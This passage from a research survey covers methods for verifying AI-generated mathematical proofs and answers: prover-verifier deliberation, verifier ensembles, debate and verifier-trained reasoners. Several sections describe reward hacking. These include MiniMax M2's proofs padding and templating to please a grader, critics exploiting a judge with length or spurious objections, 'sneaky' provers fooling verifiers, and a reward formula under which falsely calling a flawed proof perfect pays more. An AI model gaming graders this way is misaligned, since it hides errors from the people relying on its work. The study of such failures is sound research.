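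Another reader pointed out that Elasky and colleagues only tested critics and judges from the same model family. A judge may find it easier to follow a critic that reasons as it does, but the two may also miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely and said they would test pairings across families. Measuring the critic's advantage in advance would not reveal this problem, because a critic can be better than the judge on average and still accept the same misquoted theorem as the judge.

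## Experiments in which the verifier gives the verdict itself

In the experiments with a separate judge, the judge sometimes ignored a correct objection. That can't happen when the verifier gives the verdict, but then nobody overrules a verifier that objects wrongly or gives in too soon.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) is the most direct test of this arrangement. It builds on earlier work about what repeated checks by a person can guarantee, but replaces the person with a language model. The guarantee no longer holds, because the model can miss flaws and reject sound arguments, so the paper measures how well the model's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. The method, called prover-verifier deliberation, is meant to tell a user which answers to rely on, rather than to make more answers right.

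### How prover-verifier deliberation runs

1. The reasoner picks an answer to a multiple-choice question. It says in one sentence why the answer is right, lists three to five sub-claims that someone could check separately, and explains how they fit together.
2. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges. It rejects if it finds a clear error. To challenge, it picks the weakest sub-claim and asks one question about it.
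3. The reasoner defends that sub-claim in more detail, and may change its answer. The verifier then gives another verdict.
4. If the verifier has taken twelve turns without accepting or rejecting, the attempt counts as rejected.
5. The reasoner may then get a new attempt, with a short summary of what went wrong. Most of the experiments allow one attempt and one allows six. If no attempt succeeds, the most common final answer stands, marked as unreliable.

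The verifier has no answer key and does not see the reasoner's private reasoning. An attempt that ends on the verifier's t-th turn takes 2t model calls, so an immediate acceptance takes two.

### Why a revised answer does not count

The system reports an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the reasoner never changed its answer. If the reasoner switches from B to D under questioning and the verifier accepts D, the system withholds D. Sedoc and colleagues treat the change as evidence that the reasoner was unsure. The change is also suspect because a reasoner that switches whenever the verifier challenges it may end on the option that the verifier is worst at finding fault with.

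The aim of proof repair is to revise the proof. Aletheia, a research agent that Trinh, Bingham and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, generates, verifies and revises its proofs in a loop. Revising a proof changes the argument but not the theorem, and a gap in the first draft is only weak evidence that the theorem is false. A new multiple-choice answer is a new claim. The rule against revision therefore suits mathematical tasks that ask for an answer, such as a number or a true-or-false decision. If a reasoner proves a conjecture and then disproves it after one challenge, a user should be wary of the second argument.

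The rule is also laxer than it sounds, because it applies only to the letter of the answer. In a sample dialogue, the question is how to design a quick test for a retrovirus, whose genes are made of RNA. The reasoner claims that one must convert the RNA to DNA before sequencing it. The verifier objects that modern machines can read RNA directly. The reasoner then says only that conversion is standard practice and keeps its answer, which the verifier accepts. The answer is right, and the system counts it as unchanged although the reasoner has abandoned a sub-claim. In a proof, that sub-claim would be a false lemma, and the verifier would have to recheck every step that used it.

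### Results on science questions

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A second test used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the figures below don't measure whether the verifier can recognize a valid proof.

| Questions | Reasoner / verifier | Share reported as reliable | Right among those | Right among the rest |
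|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | The same, with a stricter verifier | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
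| Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA the verdict is informative, but GPT-5.4-mini reached 97.6% precision while holding back many correct answers. It let through 85 answers, of which two were wrong, and held back 113, of which 71 were right. In the Gemini pairing, nine in ten of the answers that Flash-Lite held back were also right, which shows that high precision can reflect the reasoner's accuracy more than the verifier's judgment.

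The stricter verifier, instructed to challenge by default, raised precision by almost 6 points, but it roughly doubled the number of calls, from three to six, and the system reported fewer answers. In another set of runs on the same questions, described in the appendix, the standard protocol reported only 54.5% of answers, and 93.5% of those were right. The balance between caution and coverage is evidently hard to predict, so a user would have to measure it for each setup.

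On Humanity's Last Exam, the signal nearly disappeared for one pairing and reversed for another, where answers that Haiku accepted were less likely to be right than those it didn't. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognized and accepted those it could not assess. This explanation is plausible, and worrying for research mathematics, where the material will often be unfamiliar to the verifier.

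They also describe the collapse as a warning that requires no answer key. This seems wrong, because seeing that the accepted answers are worse requires knowing which answers are right. A user who applied the weak pairing to open problems would see only a normal-looking mix of verdicts.

The strongest pairing did best on mathematics. It reported its answers to 60 of the 89 mathematics questions as reliable, and 46 of those (76.7%) were right. The other 14 were wrong despite surviving questioning. Of the 29 answers it did not report as reliable, only 8 were right. This 49-point gap in accuracy is the largest for any subject, perhaps because questioning exposes a wrong step in a derivation more easily than a wrong fact.

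### Five verifiers for one competition answer

*When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues) tests AEGIS-D only on mathematics. The system filters answers to competition problems before anyone uses them to train or test models. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment. The test set has 195 proposed answers to 58 problems in combinatorics, number theory and algebra. Each problem has one right answer in the set and two or three wrong ones, for a total of 58 right and 137 wrong.

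Five verifiers examine each answer. All are GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, but with different instructions. One checks the algebra, one checks whether the theorems apply, one solves the problem independently, one checks boundary cases and whether a claimed optimum is optimal, and one does numerical and symbolic cross-checks. No reasoner defends the answer, so the dialogue is among the verifiers and lasts up to five rounds. In each round, every verifier must answer an opposing claim and carry out a new check.

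A verifier can find that the evidence supports the answer, refutes it, or is insufficient. The system accepts the answer only if at least three verifiers find support, not merely if they find no error.

| Average of three runs | Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | Right answers rejected (of 58) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.2 judge | 24.7 | 27.7 | 55.1% |
| Five verifiers in dialogue | 3.0 | 21.0 | 92.5% |

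The system did better than the single judge in both respects, but it still rejected more than a third of the right answers. Cheng and colleagues found that some of these rejected answers were hard to check, some drew mathematically incorrect objections, and others left the verifiers with mixed evidence.

The precision of 92.5% also depends on what share of the proposed answers are right. With the same error rates, precision would be about 97% if half the answers were right. If only one in twenty were right, as might happen with guesses at open problems, precision would fall to about 60%, because the verifier would wrongly accept the same small fraction of a much larger number of wrong answers.

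It is unclear how much of the gain comes from dialogue. The system makes up to 25 calls per answer, while the single judge makes one. Sun and colleagues also tested variations of the design. After accounting for repeated checking, they found that most of the remaining drop in false acceptances came from the strict acceptance rule and the different roles, neither of which requires the verifiers to talk to each other.

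### Checking a research proof step by step

AEGIS-D judges answers. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Yifeng Sun, 2026) tested a verifier on 21 complete AI-written proofs for FirstProof, a set of research questions from mathematicians. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

The verifier starts by splitting the proof into small steps, rather than by looking for errors. It tries to write out each step in more detail, keeping to the original line of reasoning. For each step it must list what it takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside, and which trivial facts it uses. Every outside theorem needs an exact statement, a proof or a precise source, and a note on why it applies. This rule would have been a good defence against the misquoted theorem about primes in short intervals.

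Every step begins as open. It becomes verified when the detailed version is complete, and flawed only if the verifier can show a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. The fault is then checked again, and if it is only a quibble, the step goes back to open. The verifier accepts the proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if a flaw is confirmed or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

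The comparison methods used models from the same generation with simpler instructions. A rejection counted as correct only if the method also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
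| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-level verifier | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The step-level verifier rejected all ten invalid proofs, including one from Aletheia that every simpler method accepted in every run. But a verifier that read one sentence at a time gave just as many correct verdicts, with one more false acceptance and one fewer false rejection. Most of the improvement over reading the whole proof at once may therefore come from reading it in small pieces. The sample is also very small, and a verifier that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. The three runs add little evidence because the verdicts were the same each time.

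Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that the model had learned from public discussions of these proofs. Even if so, the elaborate method has not yet been shown to beat a well-worded request.

In each of the three false rejections, the verifier's objection had some basis. One proof assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. Specialists in the area take this for granted, but the general definition does not require it. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Specialists assume in practice that these entries are positive, but the stated conditions allow them to be zero.

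A reasoner could have resolved these objections in one round by stating the missing assumption, but the verifier was working alone. When Sun gave it the reference solution to the first problem, it accepted the proof. This is a good argument for dialogue, since repeating the check without a reasoner would not supply the missing convention. The verifier would still have to confirm that the convention exists, because otherwise a reasoner could defend any gap in a proof as conventional.

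### Several checks, one objection

A simpler way to use more computation is to run several checks that do not communicate. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reject a proof if any check reports an error. The olympiad pipeline applies the same idea when it requires five acceptances.

They found that taking a majority vote among the checks had almost no effect. A majority vote discards a flaw that only a minority of the checks find. Suppose each of five independent checks has a 30% chance of finding a subtle flaw in a proof. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but the chance that at least three do is only 16%, which is worse than a single check.

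As in the olympiad pipeline, stricter checking also rejects more correct proofs. Cheng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested the answers to newly written problems. Their judge had to tell right answers from altered ones in five trials. On 50 calibration items, raising the requirement from four correct verdicts to all five reduced false acceptances from one to zero but increased false rejections from three to fourteen.

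Huang and colleagues tried three versions. The simple one checks the whole proof several times. The vertical one divides the proof into blocks of a few lines and focuses one check on each block. The progressive one checks the whole proof, then the halves, then the quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three levels, it needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks per proof, and far fewer on average if most of the proofs are bad.

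All three versions caught more flawed proofs as the number of checks grew, and the progressive version was the most efficient. With GPT-5-mini, the simple and progressive versions also gained more from extra tokens than a single, longer check did. They accepted somewhat fewer correct proofs, especially with weaker models.

Some of those apparent false rejections were mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 supposedly correct olympiad solutions that GPT-5 had rejected. In nine they found a critical error that the graders had missed, in another nine a minor one, and in only two was the objection nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 13 of 15 objections were nonsense. The reviewers were judging their own method, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the one-objection rule suits strong verifiers and can be ruinous with weak ones. (One of their three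 test sets is less informative, because GPT-5 produced its labels using the progressive method itself.)

### Whether dialogue is worth its cost

For questions with a short answer, the usual alternative to dialogue is self-consistency, which means asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer. Sedoc and colleagues compared their protocol with eight samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting an answer as reliable only if all eight agreed. This rule accepted 72% of the GPQA answers, and 91.5% of those were right. The strict version of deliberation did worse on both measures, accepting 65% with 89.9% precision.

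Self-consistency and strict deliberation did not use equal compute. Self-consistency took eight calls, and strict deliberation took about six, some of them to a smaller model. Nobody tested agreement among three or four samples, which would have been the fairest comparison for the version that used less compute.

The two methods make partly different mistakes. The eight samples agreed on a wrong answer twelve times, and strict deliberation withheld eight of those answers. But it also withheld 27 right answers on which the samples agreed. Both methods endorsed an answer for 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right. Questioning may therefore work better as a second filter than as a replacement for sampling.

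A larger literature studies a looser kind of debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers before voting. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested it on 23 open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples, which produces the same number of responses. On grade-school mathematics problems, average accuracy was 87.9% for one answer, 91.2% after debate and 91.0% for the vote. Across all their tasks, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because the agents had to reread the transcript. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found only a slight average advantage over voting, with many gains and losses that cancelled out. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) note in *Detection Without Correction*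 that earlier gains from debate have failed to replicate on recent frontier models.

In Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, accuracy over several kinds of question rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat in later rounds. They also found that long transcripts had exceeded the length some models could read, without any warning. When they fixed this, debate went from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it. The same fault is worth checking for when running many rounds on a long proof, since a verifier that can no longer read the opening definitions may still give a confident verdict.

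There is a simple theoretical reason to expect such results. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that an agent that reads m tokens from each of n − 1 others has (n − 1)m fewer tokens for its own reasoning. If more reasoning never hurts, independent samples do at least as well on the same budget, unless the messages let a model solve problems it could not solve by thinking longer.

Reading other answers can also do harm. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of one small model on arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers. Each copy saw the reasoning of the other nine in one condition and only its own previous answer in another. The team then voted in both conditions.

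| Model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |

Chance could explain the difference for Llama but not the collapse of Ministral. Copies of Ministral that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other copies' responses. Qwen's copies corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, but they also adopted the majority's previous answer 73% of the time. Even reading solutions to *unrelated* problems gave Qwen better results (63.2%) than debate did.

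These results are stronger evidence against unstructured discussion among equals than against a verifier that questions a reasoner, because the agents all tried to solve the problem and none had the job of finding faults. The models in the last experiment were also small and could write only 350 tokens per turn. Voting on answers cannot replace the verifier of a proof, because every attempted proof of a theorem ends in the same conclusion. One can vote only on verdicts, and Huang and colleagues found that majority votes on verdicts do not help. A fair test for proofs would compare a verifier that questions the reasoner with a set of independent checks under the one-objection rule, using the same number of calls for each. None of these experiments made that comparison.

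Dialogue looks much better when the verifier has a reference solution, which it would not have for new mathematics. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let models work on 52 hard mathematics problems while asking a judge that held the reference solution whether particular intermediate claims were right. Repeated sampling scored roughly 20% to 50% lower for about the same number of tokens, not counting the judge's. The models questioning the judge could also submit another answer after hearing that one was wrong, whereas the matched budget gave Grok-4.1-fast only one attempt without questions.

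A verifier can get new information by calculating. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that works through a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, and can run Python code in both directions. It had to pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem in a standard set of competition mathematics. A version based on the small model Qwen3-4B chose a correct solution for 79.0% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for Qwen3-4B judging by reasoning alone. Part of the gain presumably comes from training, since Zhang, Fu and colleagues also trained their verifier for the task.

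## Training experiments: reasoners and verifiers that learn from each other

When a verifier with fixed weights accepts a wrong proof, it misleads one user about one theorem. If developers use that verdict to train the reasoner, the mistake also affects later proofs. In reinforcement learning, the reasoner writes several proofs of a statement, the verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the reasoner's weights to make proofs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reasoner learns to write whatever the verifier accepts, including any wrong proofs.

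The danger is greatest on problems the reasoner can't solve. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at such a problem, all of them wrong, and the verifier catches 98%. Training then reinforces only the twenty wrong proofs that get through. If this goes on, the reasoner's reward rises while its mathematics does not improve, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Prover-verifier games

Anil and others proposed training the reasoner and verifier together in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Their reasoner sends a single message, which the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier learns from examples with known answers. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that this work used only small models and small problems. They also show that a verifier who receives one message can check only problems in NP, while many rounds with one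 reasoner can extend this to PSPACE, as in Shamir's theorem. They tested their own protocols on a toy graph problem and on checking code, not on mathematics.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They alternated between training a small verifier to recognize correct solutions and training a larger reasoner in two roles. The reasoner was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role.

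The verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky reasoner's errors became subtler. People checking solutions under time pressure grew more accurate on the helpful reasoner's work and less accurate on the sneaky reasoner's. A reasoner trained only to get the right answer scored higher than the helpful one, but people found its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful reasoner's lower accuracy a legibility tax.

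The reasoner never has to respond to an objection in this game. The researchers also need an answer key to train both sides. A program can't grade a proof by comparing it with an answer key, so training on proofs needs another source of grades.

### How DeepSeek trained a verifier of proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek first collected 17,503 competition problems and used one of their models to write and revise proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap.

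The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts' score, provided its report has the right format. The reward doesn't depend on whether the listed flaws are real. If the experts gave a proof 0 because of a reversed inequality, a verifier that also gives it 0 but wrongly claims a case is missing still earns the full reward. A reasoner that acted on this report would repair the wrong part of the proof.

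Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. The verifier's new reward is

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by imaginary flaws should now earn nothing. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier itself gave those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier likes.

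*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later verifier whose reward comes from a meta-verifier that compares the verifier's reports with expert judgments. The system accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. On held-out proofs, it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

### Teaching the reasoner to criticize its own proof

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's scores to train a reasoner. The reasoner could repair a proof when the verifier pointed out a flaw, but it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. So they required it to follow each proof with a report in the verifier's format, including a score. Its reward, again provided that the format is right, is

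R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-criticism).

The quality of the self-criticism is the product of two numbers: how close the reasoner's score is to the verifier's, and how highly the meta-verifier rates the report. If the meta-verifier gives full marks whenever the two scores agree, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Reasoner's score for the proof | Reward |
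|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A bad proof with an honest report earns some reward, but much less than a good proof, so the reasoner earns the most by finding and fixing its own errors before it answers.

However, the formula rewards the reasoner for agreeing with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. Suppose the reasoner has found a fatal flaw in its proof, and the verifier and the meta-verifier have a 60% chance of missing it. Claiming that the proof is perfect earns 0.60 on average. Admitting the flaw earns 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.24, or about 0.55, because the admission earns nothing if the verifier gave the proof full marks. Admitting the flaw earns more only if the verifier is more likely than not to find it. The reasoner's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know", but this is true only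 of flaws the verifier catches.

As the reasoner improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the grading:

1. The verifier writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each report of a flaw several times, and a majority of its assessments must confirm the flaw.
3. If enough confirmed reports give the lowest score, that score becomes the label.
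4. If no report contains a real flaw, the label is 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. It is essentially the one-objection rule with a filter for false objections. It also makes blind spots worse, because a proof whose flaw no report mentions is labeled 1, and the next verifier learns to treat such proofs as correct.

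### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, producing 4,096 reports before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports, and wrote a new version for each proof-report pair. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Experts graded the best proof of each problem. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. In all, it fully solved 20 of 24 problems. Every fully correct proof passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

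These results are good evidence that a trained verifier can guide a search for correct proofs. But when a competition asks for a proof, the statement is true, so even a wrong proof has a true conclusion. A reasoner working on open conjectures will also try to prove false statements, and it can get a full score on those only by getting the verifier to accept a wrong proof.

The grading rules also don't allow a citation in place of a proof. This would have ruled out the misquoted theorem about primes in short intervals, but it would be hard to follow in research, where most proofs depend on published theorems whose proofs are too long to repeat.

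### A critique of the critique

DeepSeek's training follows one of the ideas behind the 2018 proposal, that a criticism can itself be wrong. The verifier criticizes the proof, and the meta-verifier criticizes the verifier's report. Shao and colleagues found that checking an alleged flaw was easier than finding one from scratch, and that models needed fewer examples to learn it. The second critique is also easier than the first in debate.

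It differs from a debate in most other respects. The reasoner doesn't reply to the verifier while the reward is being decided, and the meta-verifier assesses the report without arguing for the proof. The exchange stops after two levels, while a debate can continue until a weak judge can settle the point. The verifier is rewarded for matching the experts' grades, or the automatic labels that replaced them, and not for defeating the reasoner.

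That last difference is probably an advantage. Rewarding a verifier for every proof it rejects encourages it to invent flaws, so the training needs a judge good enough to catch them. DeepSeek's verifier is not rewarded this way, but its training depends on a supply of reliable grades.

### How proofs learned to please a grader

MiniMax's *MaxProof*, an account by another Chinese company of how it trained its M3 model, also describes what went wrong with M2, the previous generation. A single automatic grader scored M2's proofs against a marking scheme. The scores rose during training, but the proofs had mostly changed in other ways:

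- They grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, since a long text is more likely to contain whatever the marking scheme mentions.
- Between 70% and 80% came to use the same kind of template, with numbered steps and a "Verification" section. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%.
- At the hardest step, they used phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of an argument.
- Their style drifted towards whatever this particular grader preferred.

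MiniMax compared the training scores with those of an independent grader. The share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but no more than 0.3 from the independent grader rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. Testing the training grader beforehand would have missed most of the problem, because the reasoner had not yet learned to write the proofs that fooled it.

For M3, MiniMax used three graders and took the lowest of their scores as the reward. The graders drew on two outside models, and some had a marking scheme while others had to find errors without one. If the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the proof earns 0.2 rather than the average of 0.63. A proof now has to score well with every grader, so learning to satisfy just one is no longer enough.

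Like the one-objection rule, taking the lowest score marks down more of the correct proofs, but MiniMax considers the tradeoff worthwhile. Marking down correct proofs slows learning, but if wrong proofs get high scores, training makes them more common.

MiniMax also rejected overlong answers automatically and had a model rewrite each proof in a standard format before grading, which removed much of the benefit of templates. MiniMax introduced these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from taking the lowest score.

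### What repeated repair added

MiniMax trained M3 to verify and repair proofs as well as write them. In verifier training, 70% of the reward was for correctly describing the errors and 30% was for the right verdict, so guessing the verdict alone earned little reward. In repair training, the model saw a flawed proof with a report of its errors and wrote several new versions. MiniMax trained it on the versions that the graders considered correct or nearly correct. These examples took almost no extra work to collect because earlier training had produced many flawed proofs with error reports.

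To solve a competition problem, M3 typically starts with 32 proofs and checks each four times. In each round it picks four promising proofs and writes two new versions of each. One version repairs the reported errors and keeps the rest, and the other uses a different approach. It writes both because repair alone can waste rounds on a hopeless approach, and a rewrite can ruin a proof that was nearly right. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two proofs pass all their checks. MiniMax requires two because a single perfect score may be a mistake. The model then compares the best candidates in pairs to choose its answer.

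*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the same system, reports 35 points out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the gold-medal threshold. According to *Generate, Critique, Repair*, a summary of the paper by Engineer's Codex, the model scored 27 and 26 with a single attempt. Solutions to three of the hard International Olympiad problems appeared only in rounds 7, 10 and 7.

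The late solutions are the clearest evidence that repeated repair helps. But repair does not account for the whole gain of eight to ten points, because some of the first 32 proofs were already correct and the system only had to select them. The final comparison also sometimes failed to pick the best proof available.

One of the largest improvements came from changing the verifier's instructions so that M3 had to separate what the proof stated from what the verifier had worked out itself. Without this rule, a capable verifier tends to fill in a missing argument and then give the reasoner credit for it. The rule would be worth adding to any proof verifier, trained or not.

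### A critic that trains alongside the reasoner

DeepSeek and MiniMax relied on strong graders, whereas Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opposing critic could protect a weak one. They trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to play both reasoner and critic on competition-style problems. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which had fixed weights and solved only 67% of the validation problems itself. The reasoner wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the reasoner, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

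| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. After the peak, training without a critic kept raising the reward while accuracy fell and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, both accuracy and the judge's performance held up for much longer. This difference matters more than the 45% figure because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need training that doesn't go wrong if they continue too long.

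The critic can hack the judge as well. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every game because the judge favoured length, much as M2's grader had. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also report that in a concurrent experiment by Wells and others, the reasoner became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

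150 words are enough for a small counterexample, but perhaps not for explaining why a long case analysis is incomplete. This experiment also scored only final answers, and nobody has yet shown that a critic protects a weak judge in the same way when the reward depends on the whole proof.

### Helpful and misleading critics

A reasoner in a multi-round exchange also has to decide which objections to accept. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, trained this skill directly:

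1. The reasoner solves a problem with a known answer.
2. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake.
3. The reasoner, which doesn't know which critic it faces, keeps or revises its answer.

The reasoner wins if its final answer is right, and it earns extra if its first answer was also right. The helpful critic wins if the reasoner corrects a wrong answer, and the misleading critic wins if the reasoner abandons a right one. After each round of games, Wang and colleagues trained all three on their successful responses.

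Two rounds of training had these effects on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems solved | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| Competition problems solved | 49.4% | 51.7% |
| Steps in competition solutions correctly judged right or wrong | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| Change in grade-school accuracy after rechecking its own answers | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |

The model improved far more at judging steps than at solving problems. Training only on correct solutions did about as well on solving, so the critics seem to have mainly improved checking.

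Training with only the helpful critic or only the misleading one left the model worse at correcting its own competition answers than it had been before. This makes sense because a reasoner trained only with helpful critics can succeed by always accepting criticism, and one trained only with misleading critics can succeed by always rejecting it. Repair training like MiniMax's has a similar weakness because every example contains a flawed proof.

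The helpful critic in this game appears only when the answer is wrong, so a reasoner could learn to recognize the critic's style instead of checking the mathematics. Training the misleading critic makes this harder. The reasoner also improved at judging steps in a test without a critic, which suggests that it learned more than style.

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a critic to detect planted errors. A sneaky model changes one correct step in a solution, for example by writing the binary number 1011001 in base 4 as 11121 when it should be 1121. The change counts as an error only if another model that reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step never reaches it from the altered one. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. This method needs no human grading,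 but it does need a final answer to compare. It also leaves out errors that a solver can recover from, which may well include a false lemma in the proof of a true theorem.

### A first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate has a theorem about honest play at equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training can reach an equilibrium. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) was the first attempt to test this, using questions about long reading passages, not mathematics. Alice (the reasoner) claims that a particular answer is right and splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob (the estimator) gives each sub-claim a probability. A stronger language model judges the last sub-claim in place of a person.

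Alice and Bob were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Bob trained after every round to minimize the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 or 0). Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Alice trained by reinforcement learning every fifth round. Training lasted at most 100 rounds, so she had at most about 20 updates.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to run 120 rounds.

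A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version shows part of the problem. Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%. If the sub-claims don't bear on the answer, even accurate probabilities for them don't help determine whether the answer is correct. Alice then gets no useful signal from Bob's errors, and Bob has nothing consistent to learn from because her sub-claims are poor.

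The evidence doesn't establish Guan and Hou's claim that the failure reflects a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, rather than a simple lack of scale. They used small models and shallow debates, which they list as limitations, and they gave Alice few updates. Alice barely changed, so she can't have learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses much, although Guan and Hou write that the players came to do this. The experiment also doesn't test the protocol's main promise, because it didn't include deliberately obfuscated arguments.

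Their proposed next steps seem sensible. They would first make the final check reliable, then train Bob on coherent sub-claims until his probabilities are good, and only then let Alice learn against him. Mathematics would suit the first step because a program can check many small claims exactly.

### What would have to hold for training to produce honesty

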